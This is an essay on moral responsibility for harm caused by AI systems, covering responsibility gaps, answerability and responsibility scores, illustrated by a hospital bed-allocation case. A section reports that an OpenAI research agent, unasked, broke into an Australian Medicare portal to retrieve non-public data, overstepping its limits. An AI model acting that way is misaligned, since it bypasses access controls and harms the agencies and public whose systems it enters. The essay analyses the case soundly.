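One objection is that nobody can define ethics in terms a computer could use. Formosa and Ryan answer that nobody could write out the rules for expert play at the board game Go either, but programs learned to play it. Another objection is that people want robots as servants, and it would be wrong to keep a moral agent in servitude. They reply that a robot vacuum cleaner needs no moral skills, and that having simple ones would not give a machine rights. Critics also object that people disagree about ethics. Formosa and Ryan respond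 that there is broad agreement in particular fields, such as medical ethics.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Formosa and Ryan mainly defend explicit ethical agents without consciousness. They would include in this category a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because that produces more happiness. One can approve of such a car, or reject it as crude, without deciding whether it could ever be to blame. Sison and Redín note that neither side argues explicitly from a particular school of ethics.

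Gudmunsen argues, more unusually, for building artificial moral agents because their non-human point of view could expose biases that all humans share. These machines would need values of their own, and most hospitals would not want such machines in charge of a ward.

Semler objects to handing moral decisions to existing systems even when their results are accurate. If the hospital's software allocated beds by itself, the allocation would be mere behaviour, when it should be an action that someone performs for reasons. Ms Ortiz would go without the bed although nobody had decided that she should. This is a real loss, but its size depends on how the hospital uses the software. If the staff had chosen and published the rule it applies, they would have acted for reasons when they adopted it, much as they would if they had agreed to draw lots.

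### The system's share in the bed case

For Floridi and Sanders, the ranking system is accountable for putting Mr Hale first if it meets their three criteria, and the hospital should then correct or withdraw it. They would call it responsible only if it also had the right mental states. Behdadi and Munthe would ask what holding it responsible could achieve. For a program that sorts patients by estimated survival, a repair would achieve anything that holding it responsible could, and more effectively.

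Véliz, Sparrow and Sarma assign no blame to the system, and the second argument from Purves and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most critics who have considered the question hold humans responsible for a machine's actions. Sparrow goes further and holds designers or users responsible even for what they could not anticipate, which is hard to reconcile with the knowledge condition for blame. Véliz would reconsider if machines developed feelings, while Sarma thinks no progress could change the verdict for systems built on optimisation.

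Semler and Gudmunsen also give today's systems no share of responsibility, but they allow that later systems could have one. A future system might understand why a patient's wishes matter, be able to ask about them and have values of its own. If such a system ranked Mr Hale first without asking whether he would accept a ventilator, it could be partly to blame for the mistake, and so could Dr Lind, who did not ask either.

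## Whether anyone is responsible when an AI system causes harm

If the ranking system cannot bear responsibility, it may seem obvious that the people who built and used it bear all of it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody does, and Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. In outline, their argument is:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
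2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning system does, or can foresee it.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when a learning system causes harm, nobody is responsible.

*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) quotes Matthias's reason for the second step. The rules of a learning machine "are not fixed during the production process", because the machine can change them while it runs. This is less true of today's language models, most of which keep the same settings while people use them. But nobody wrote their rules either, and developers cannot predict every answer, so the difficulty remains.

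Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not predict what it would learn, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

The argument does not fit the bed case, because Dr Lind approved the ranking. Suppose instead that the hospital lets the system fill beds overnight without anyone's approval. The system has learned from old records to favour patients with short notes. The company tested it very carefully but missed this. Ms Ortiz, whose notes are long because she has been ill for years, loses the bed and dies.

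### What can go missing

In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap. The table applies each one to the overnight system.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | Nobody at the company or the hospital was careless |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | The staff cannot tell the family why Ms Ortiz came second |
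| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to citizens | The health minister cannot tell parliament how hospitals allocate beds |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and accept it | Each engineer assumes that somebody else checks how the system treats long-term patients |

Closing one of these gaps may leave another open. Better software might let the staff explain exactly why Ms Ortiz came second, but there would still be nobody to blame. The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to fix, because the company can assign the missing duty to someone before any harm occurs.

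John Danaher described a further problem, the retribution gap. People who suffer a serious wrong usually want someone punished. If a robot caused the harm, punishing it is pointless, and its makers and owners may not deserve punishment. Danaher worried that people would then look for a scapegoat. Scapegoating is a real danger, but wanting to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves punishment.

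Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, adds the "proxy gap", which concerns digital or robotic avatars that use a language model to speak and act for a particular person. People are normally responsible for what their representatives do, but someone whose avatar translates a lecture or negotiates for them neither chooses its words nor knows them in advance. Constantinescu would still hold the person responsible under four conditions, which concern their understanding of the technology, how closely the model is fitted to them, their right to veto what it does, and their control over the outcome.

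### How much control and foresight people keep

Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. They do not choose each target, but they are in command and can decide whether to send the weapon out at all. An officer who orders human soldiers into a village is in much the same position, and few people would fully excuse that officer because someone else fired the gun.

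Constantinescu's distinction between process control and outcome control supports this reply. People often gain control over an outcome by giving up control over the process, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox. A hospital might hand its rankings to software because fewer patients die that way. It then gains control over the outcome it cares about most, its death rate, and it would be odd if this made it less responsible for that outcome. However, controlling the death rate does not give the hospital control over what happens to Ms Ortiz.

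Much the same is true of foresight. One of Matthias's examples is a system for diagnosing lung cancer, which its designers set to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Healthy people then suffer worry, expense and the side effects of treatment they never needed, apparently without anyone being responsible. Suppose the system screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest. The designers can predict about 495 false alarms, but not who will get them. This leaves no responsibility gap, because the designers chose the setting that produces this number and people can ask them to justify it. They have a good answer if the setting saves enough lives, and may be to blame if it doesn't.

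Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. The company could have foreseen that its system might learn some unfair pattern, since learned systems often do. But it could not have listed every possible pattern, and we are assuming that it tested for as many as a careful company would. Most people would not blame it for failing to check whether the system relied on the length of patients' notes. So people keep more control and foresight than Matthias allowed, but probably not enough to make someone blameworthy in every case.

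Daniel Tigard rejects the gap for another reason. According to Constantinescu, Tigard thinks there is no gap once we are clear about what responsibility is. People hold one another responsible in several ways, such as asking for reasons, demanding changes and punishing, and some of these remain available when others do not. This is a good reply to the claim that *no* responsibility is left, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whom to blame.

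### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs accepts that there may be responsibility gaps but sees little reason to worry about them. Insurance can compensate victims, and regulators can order repairs or ban a product, without first showing that a particular person deserves blame. If the overnight system saved many more patients than doctors did, giving it up just to have someone to blame would seem perverse.

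Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than "calamities that happen but don't bother anyone". Calling something a gap implies that something is missing that ought to be there. Champagne is right about the word "gap", but Königs could drop it and say that when nobody is at fault, nobody is responsible and nobody needs to be, as when lightning sets fire to a barn. Champagne would then have to explain what the victims of an AI system are missing that the barn's owner is not.

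One possible explanation is that people built the AI system and chose to use it, whereas nobody chose the lightning. The family can therefore reasonably ask why the hospital let software fill beds overnight.

Danaher has also argued that responsibility gaps can be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. A doctor who must deny one of two patients a bed may feel guilty for years, and letting a machine decide could spare the doctor that guilt. But drawing lots could do the same, and a family can check the fairness of a lottery much more easily than that of a learned system.

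### Taking responsibility and being assigned it

Other philosophers accept that nobody may be responsible when the harm occurs, but hold that somebody can become responsible. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that military commanders must agree beforehand to accept blame and punishment for any harm their autonomous weapons cause. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects this proposal and argues that people can instead make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, just by saying that they are, much as a patient's consent makes an operation permissible. The hospital's medical director could tell Ms Ortiz's family, "I will answer for this", and the family could then expect the director to explain why the hospital trusted the system.

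Someone who declares that they take responsibility for a harm more plausibly acquires a duty to answer for it than becomes guilty of it. A director who says "blame me" does not become blameworthy by saying so, just as an innocent prisoner does not become guilty by confessing. But if taking responsibility is optional, the responsibility gap remains whenever nobody volunteers.

Trystan Goetze uses the idea of moral entanglement to argue that computing professionals are so closely bound up with the systems they build that they ought to take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even if they are not at fault. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and offer to pay, even if they supervised the child perfectly well. The comparison is persuasive about apologies and repairs, but it doesn't support punishment.

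In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) argues that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should be assigned whether or not anyone accepts it. It should go mainly to people who intentionally and voluntarily did something that caused the situation to be out of control, and who expected to benefit personally from doing it. Gong thinks there is at least one such person in every apparent responsibility gap.

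For the overnight system, the obvious candidates are the company's owners, who wanted profit, and perhaps hospital managers who hoped to meet their targets. It seems fair that people who gain from a risk should pay when it goes wrong. But suppose a volunteer wrote the software and gave it away, and the managers expected only healthier patients. Then either nobody meets the second condition, or "personal benefit" includes the satisfaction of helping people and the condition excludes hardly anyone. The proposal is also better for deciding who should pay than who is to blame, because someone can expect a profit and still act carefully.

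### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is sober and attentive, the lorry is in good order, and nobody could have stopped in time. We would still be shocked if he called it bad luck, said it had nothing to do with him and drove on. Williams used the case to illustrate "agent-regret", the particular sorrow people feel about harm they themselves caused.

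Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the same case to argue that there is no responsibility gap in the first place. An answerable person has to say what they were trying to do and why they thought it acceptable, whereas a witness only reports what happened. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- the person caused the harm or contributed to it;
- the person had an obligation, beforehand, to guard against that type of harm.

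The driver meets both conditions, because he hit the child and every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people. Kiener calls this *strict* answerability because it requires no fault. It differs from strict liability in law, where a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were. A strictly answerable person can escape blame by showing that they took proper care, but still has to give an answer.

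Because of the condition about obligations, the view does not cover every accident. Giubilini reports that Kiener thinks someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it owes no explanation, because people opening doors have no obligation to guard against breaking vases. That seems slightly too lenient, since most of us would apologise. But we would think much worse of a driver who said nothing to the child's parents than of someone who did not mention the vase.

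Many philosophers would deny that the driver is answerable. David Shoemaker holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, which they show by standing by their reasons or seeing what they should do differently next time. The driver had no reason to hit the child and has nothing to correct. Kiener argues that this leaves out what the driver owes the parents.

Kiener's argument builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I promised to take my children to the beach today and cannot, my promise still gives me a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least saying sorry. Kiener extends this to obligations to guard against harm. The driver took every precaution to keep pedestrians safe, but the child was still killed. The next best thing is to go to the parents, tell them what happened, show that he had been careful and assure them that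 he took their child's life seriously. Refusing would injure them a second time by treating the death as no concern of his. Even if they already know that he was careful, they have a right to hear it from him.

Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof. A critic could say instead that the driver should speak to the parents out of kindness, but kindness would not explain why the parents seem entitled to *demand* an explanation from the driver, when they could only hope for sympathy from a passer-by.

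### Many people who must answer

When an AI system replaces the driver, many people are answerable instead of one. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, designs a self-driving car to speed up whenever its sensors detect a clear road. In fog, the sensors occasionally mistake a brief gap for clear conditions. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Although neither Carol nor Dan was at fault, both must answer for the crash because both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against accidents.

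The same is true of testers, regulators, interface designers and executives whose work contributed to the crash. Kiener does not think that adding people makes any of them less than answerable. Someone who made a small contribution may have a weaker duty to answer, which is a question of how responsibility is divided, but they are still answerable. The causal condition does exclude some people. If Carol had written only a backup program that never ran, she would not have to answer for the crash, even if her program would also have failed.

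Kiener therefore concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. This creates a practical dilemma, because nobody has the time or means to make hundreds of people answer, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Someone who is already answerable can resolve the dilemma by volunteering to take responsibility. If a medical director volunteers to answer for the overnight system, for example, the family can put their questions to one person without treating that person unfairly.

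Kiener's account may make too many people answerable for harm. It assumes that everyone involved in developing an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the harm it might do. Companies often hire people at low wages to label the examples a system learns from. On Kiener's account, a person who labelled hospital records for a few weeks would owe Ms Ortiz's family an answer, but it is hard to believe that the family could demand one. The condition about obligations works best for people with definite duties, such as doctors. Giubilini points out that health professionals accept a duty of care that people outside the profession do not have.

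A more basic objection is that Matthias was asking who is to blame, and strict answerability does not settle that. If everyone involved with the overnight system was careful, Ms Ortiz's family may hear fifty honest explanations and still have nobody to blame, so the gap in culpability is no smaller. Some of the gap in moral accountability may remain too, because on Kiener's account an answer need not be detailed. An engineer could meet the duty by saying, sincerely, that the team had done its best and that nobody yet knows why the system ranked Ms Ortiz second.

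Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that is not a gap, because nobody needs to be. A fair and workable system for making people answer to one another would build trust and encourage care. With that system in place, Kiener sees no remaining need for blame unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. Anyone who still believes in a gap has to explain what purpose blame would serve.

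This is a strong reply for accidents, since nobody thinks the lorry driver's innocence means that somebody else must be responsible. But the harm an AI system causes does not always look like an accident. If a doctor had put Ms Ortiz second because her notes were long, the family could have resented it as an insult as well as a loss. When software does the same thing, they have nobody to resent. Perhaps that is only a disappointed expectation, but Kiener's comparison with the driver does not account for this difference.

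### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it found a way to make the server behind a Medicare statistics portal carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also place the breach in June, but ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*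 (2026), an Associated Press report, dates it to 18 July.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. According to the email, the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had read patients' records or personal information. The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

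Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month, after complaining by phone to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. The company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

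The break-in itself looks like the kind of case Matthias describes. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the agent to someone climbing a fence that was not very high, and stressed that "It wasn't asked to." OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend. Presumably nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaw in the portal, so nobody could have foreseen this particular attack.

Himmelreich's point about commanders still applies here. People at OpenAI decided to run an agent that could reach live websites and had fewer safeguards than a public product. Whether they deserve blame for that decision depends on what they knew at the time. If earlier agents had tried to get around refusals, a breach of some kind was foreseeable, even if this particular one was not. If there had been no such signs and the team had taken reasonable precautions, the case for blame would be much weaker.

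Whatever the truth about the break-in, somebody can be to blame for the delay in reporting it. OpenAI's staff knew of the breach for at least 29 days before they told the agency, and people, not a learning system, decided when to write and which address to use. Albanese said that the company had taken "way too long".

OpenAI meets both of Gong's conditions, because it chose to run the agent and expected to benefit from training and testing its models. That seems a good reason to make the company pay for securing the portal. But OpenAI would meet the conditions even if it had taken almost no precautions, or excellent ones, and most people would want to know how good its precautions were.

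Kiener's later view fits the breach better than his earlier one. Albanese complained to Altman days before OpenAI published its apology. If he had also asked for an explanation, it would have been absurd to tell him to wait until OpenAI volunteered to be answerable. Relying on companies to take responsibility voluntarily also lets them choose what that involves. In its apology, OpenAI wrote that one way it would "take accountability" was to help develop ways for companies and governments to handle such incidents. That may be useful, but if OpenAI was answerable all along, Australians are entitled to decide what to ask.

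Those who trained the agent, set up its task, supervised its security and approved the work all plausibly meet Kiener's conditions. So may officials at Services Australia, who had a duty to protect the portal. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee, and the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that Altman did not attend. Sending a senior officer is a common solution to Kiener's dilemma, and the choice is not arbitrary, because a senior officer speaks for the company. But it can also let the people who made the important choices avoid ever explaining them. A further question, about groups, is whether the company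 itself can be responsible, over and above its members.

The breach also shows why answers may not be enough. A person who did what the agent did could face prosecution, and Albanese said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could. Computer-crime offences usually require intent, so the inquiry might find that nobody committed one. There could then be a full explanation of the break-in and nobody to blame for it. That would be tolerable in this case, because the government said that no personal information had been accessed, Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive", and the portal has been closed. If the agent had published a million patients' records, an explanation and an apology would seem much less adequate, even though nobody at OpenAI would have been any more careless.

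## How responsibility for one outcome is divided

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that two people can both be fully responsible for the same harm. In a passage that Kiener quotes, he distinguishes being fully responsible for something from being solely responsible for it, and writes that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". He therefore rejects the idea that each person has only a share of the responsibility, which shrinks as more people become involved.

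Suppose two nurses hear the same alarm, and each ignores it to finish a phone call. The fact that both were careless does not make each only half responsible. Zimmerman argues that another person's wrongdoing does not excuse or justify yours, so it cannot by itself reduce your responsibility.

### Being enough and being needed

In Kiener's fog example, the engineer Carol's software and the car owner Dan's tyres together cause a crash. Philosophers call this joint causation, because each contribution is necessary and neither is enough alone. In another version, a hidden fault in Carol's software makes the car accelerate, and so do the settings Dan has chosen. Either would have caused the crash alone, which is called overdetermination. The philosopher Sara Bernstein describes overdetermination as "double the causation" and compares joint causation to teamwork.

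Kiener applies Zimmerman's distinction to the overdetermined crash. Carol and Dan each caused it, so each is fully responsible for it, in the sense that each must answer for it, though neither is at fault. Joint causation is harder because each person only contributes to the outcome. Under Bernstein's proposed principle of proportionality, a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution. But the principle does not settle whether people contribute more when all of them are needed for the outcome or when any one of them would be enough, because that depends on what causation is.

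Suppose two gunmen shoot the same man. In one case, either bullet would have killed him on its own. In the other, the bullets are joint causes, and he dies only because both hit him. On a "productive" theory, to cause something is to transfer energy to it, so joint causes are less responsible because each bullet supplies too little energy to kill. On a "counterfactual" theory, to cause something is to make a difference to whether it happens. Joint causes are then more responsible, because each gunman makes a difference only when the death takes both bullets. Neither result is attractive as a measure of blame, because the gunmen did the same thing with the same intention in both cases, and the only difference is whether the victim could have survived one bullet.

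Kiener also objects to Bernstein's argument for the principle, which is that people are responsible only for what they cause, and therefore only for the part of an outcome that they cause. Kiener replies that causing part of something differs from partly causing it. Two labourers who each dig half a trench cause a part each, but a death has no parts, and each gunman partly caused the whole of it. Similarly, the system and Dr Lind each partly caused the whole bed to be given away, rather than giving away half each. Kiener still accepts the principle on other grounds, and suggests that people with a greater degree of responsibility may be the first to ask for an explanation.

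### A score for each contribution

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the counterfactual idea into a number. Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this contribution. Anything that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

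The table applies this to several ways the hospital might decide who gets the bed. The outcome is defined as Mr Hale getting the bed, because nobody knows whether it would have saved Ms Ortiz.

| How the hospital decides | What happens | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Hale gets the bed only if the system ranks him first and Dr Lind approves | Both do so | System 1, Dr Lind 1 |
| Mr Hale gets the bed unless the system and Dr Lind both prefer Ms Ortiz | Both prefer Mr Hale | System 1/2, Dr Lind 1/2 |
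| Dr Lind, another doctor and the system vote | Mr Hale wins 3–0 | 1/2 each |
| The same three vote | Mr Hale wins 2–1 | 1 for each member of the majority, 0 for the dissenter |

These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a fixed total. In the 2–1 vote they add up to 2. But each person's score falls when more people than necessary support a decision, and Zimmerman thinks responsibility cannot fall in this way. On a unanimous panel of 11, each member would score 1/6. If the score measured blame, a hospital could reduce its doctors' blame by adding reviewers who always agreed with them.

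Chockler and Halpern do not intend that use. They deliberately omit people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, although they consider both necessary for moral questions. They remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Something without a mind can be critical, and the ranking system scores as highly as Dr Lind in the first row of the table. If a second bed was out of use because of a broken pump, the pump also scores 1 for Ms Ortiz's going without a bed, but nobody would blame it. A high score for the system is therefore no evidence that it is morally responsible.

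The score is a crude measure even of causal contribution. It gives 1 to the only voter in a 1–0 election and also to each of the 100 people on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, though any of those 100 might fairly say that they did not decide the vote alone.

A responsibility score can also fail to reflect the size of each contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a score of 1/2 and suggest weighting the contributions by size. By their definition, however, each person should score 1 with or without the weights, because the porch would have held if either had stayed away. The weighted formula gives the more intuitive scores of 0.9 and 0.1 only when each load would have broken the porch by itself.

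### Allowing for what people knew

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by taking into account what the person believed before acting. The degree of blame is the average of the degrees of responsibility the person might turn out to have, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

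Suppose that Dr Lind, when approving the ranking, thought there was a 10% chance that the record lacked a fact that would reverse it. If there was such a fact, the approval would be decisive in giving the bed to the wrong patient, and Dr Lind's degree of responsibility for that mistake would be 1. If there was not, no mistake would occur. The degree of blame is therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

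That figure is based on what Dr Lind actually believed, but Chockler and Halpern point out that what someone should have believed may matter more. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Relative to the doctor's actual beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that a careful doctor would have measured the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what that careful doctor would have believed, the degree of blame is high. Similarly, if Dr Lind should have asked Mr Hale about ventilation, the right probability to use is close to 1, and so is the degree of blame. Someone has to decide what a careful doctor would have found out before the formula can be applied, and the hospital and the family usually disagree about that.

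A person can also deserve a lot of blame despite a low figure. A drunk driver may have only a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody on the way home, so his degree of blame is at most 0.001. If he does kill somebody, almost everyone will think he is far more to blame than that. He deserves blame because he had no good reason to take the risk. Similarly, a 10% risk of giving the bed to the wrong patient might be reasonable if Dr Lind had seconds to decide, but inexcusable if there was plenty of time to walk over and ask.

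### Sorting the mistakes of a shared system

Some systems decide clear cases alone and pass uncertain ones to a person. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes assigning responsibility for such a system's errors by comparing each error with what would have happened if a person had decided without the AI.

| Would a person deciding alone have made the same error? | Did the system pass the case on? | Who is responsible |
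|---|---|---|
| No, so the error was avoidable | Not considered separately | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| Yes, so the error was inevitable | No | The AI system and whoever designed the rule |
| Yes, so the error was inevitable | Yes | The person who decided |

They tested this on chest X-rays that might show pneumonia, with a stronger image-recognition model standing in for the doctor. There were 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable ones in cases the system had handled itself, and 2 inevitable ones in cases it had passed to the stand-in. The stand-in doctor was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. If AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility, responsibility for the other 156 falls to the designers, or partly to nobody.

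The 83 cases are puzzling because passing them on would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues answer that they are applying the standard a responsible system should meet, which includes asking for help when in doubt. That is a fair criticism of the design, since a doctor who never seeks a second opinion is careless even on days when the second doctor would have made the same mistake. But the doctor is less clearly to blame for that day's misdiagnosis than for working that way. The person in the last row is not obviously to blame either. If any competent doctor would have misread the X-ray, the doctor who misread it still owes the patient an explanation but has a good excuse.

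The framework handles the bed case badly. The hospital's system passed every ranking to Dr Lind. Suppose that without a ranking Dr Lind would have talked to both patients and learned of Mr Hale's refusal. The framework then counts the error as avoidable and assigns responsibility to the system and its designers, and none to Dr Lind. That seems wrong, because Dr Lind saw the case and could still have asked the patients. The framework has no category for someone who would have judged better without the machine's advice.

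### A proof that the shares may not add up

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some teams of people and AI systems no acceptable division exists. They set four conditions, which they call axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
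- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is large enough to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The conditions can conflict when there is a feedback loop, in which an AI system influences a person whose response then influences the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI system two scores between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying them gives the system's autonomy. Let A be the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop, and n the number of people and systems in the smallest such loop. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

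1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can have a share.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − A.
3. So no share can be larger than 1 − A, and the shares add up to n(1 − A) at most.
4. They must add up to 1, which is impossible if A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

Suppose the ranking system continually adjusts itself to Dr Lind's approvals. The loop has two members, so the limit is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the system scores 0.8 and 0.7, its autonomy is the product, 0.56. Dr Lind and the system can have at most 0.44 of the responsibility each, which leaves 12% assigned to nobody. Extra audits would not reduce that share unless they made the system less autonomous. In the original bed case, the ranking goes to Dr Lind and nothing returns to the system. There is no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the system is.

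Tibebu and Shemtaga's medical example has a loop of one physician and two AI systems. The lowest autonomy in the loop is 0.175, far below the limit of 0.667, so they conclude that a legitimate division exists. But that division gives shares to the AI systems. If only people can be responsible, the physician can have at most 82.5% of the responsibility, and at least 17.5% is left unassigned even in this example. Their simulations of 3,000 invented teams do not address this problem, since they only confirm that the model behaves as the mathematics predicts.

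The step about foresight also looks doubtful. A doctor who does not know how a system reasons may still know from its record that it favours younger patients nine times out of ten, and so can foresee that outcome with a probability of 0.9. A bound in the paper's appendix includes the ordinary probability of the outcome, but the main proof omits it. The argument therefore seems to need a further assumption that the outcome is rare.

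Even with that repaired, two of the axioms are open to challenge. The foreseeability axiom would limit the drunk driver's share to the small chance of a death that he could foresee. The completeness axiom assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided, but if Carol and Dan are each fully responsible for the crash, their shares need not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness by citing joint and several liability, a legal doctrine under which each of several wrongdoers can owe the victim the full amount. That doctrine fits Zimmerman's view much better than theirs. They accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility belongs to the group as a whole, as in Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, and that it might disappear if coalitions could hold shares. The theorem is a reason to distrust anyone who offers exact percentages for a tightly coupled team, but a much weaker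 reason to think that nobody in the team is responsible.

### What a jury's percentages divide

Courts often have to divide responsibility into percentages. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car was using Autopilot, which assists with steering and speed but does not replace an attentive driver. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury decided in August 2025 that McGee was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

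Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury put the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share of that total was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Such a large penalty for the party with the smaller percentage would be strange if the percentages measured how much blame each party deserved.

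There is good reason not to read Tesla's 33% share as a third of the blame. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability for a defective product, which requires no proof of fault, and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. The punitive award is closer to a moral verdict, because Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for such an award. The foundation argues that the evidence fell far short, since Tesla had warned drivers repeatedly and met industry standards.

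The trial judge, Beth Bloom, disagreed and refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's part of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

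Whatever the appeals court decides, people can sensibly divide compensation into shares. The victims should receive a fixed sum once, so if one party pays more, another can pay less. Blame, however, has no fixed total. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a defect in Autopilot, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a score of 1, and Zimmerman would accept that McGee and Tesla can both be fully responsible.

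Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, want the law to reflect more of this overlap. Their proposals include presuming that everyone involved in making and using a complex technology is liable unless they can show that they owed no duty of care. They also suggest recognising partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem but not to solve it. They admit that wider liability might discourage innovation.

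The nurse who heard Mr Hale refuse ventilation may have had a duty of this kind. The nurse had no say in who got the bed, but could have written the refusal down or told Dr Lind. If a jury learned about the nurse after dividing the compensation between the company, the hospital and Dr Lind, it would have to reduce somebody's percentage to give the nurse a share. If Dr Lind's fell from 30% to 20%, Dr Lind would owe less money despite having been no more careful on the morning of the decision.

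## Whether a group of people and AI systems can be responsible

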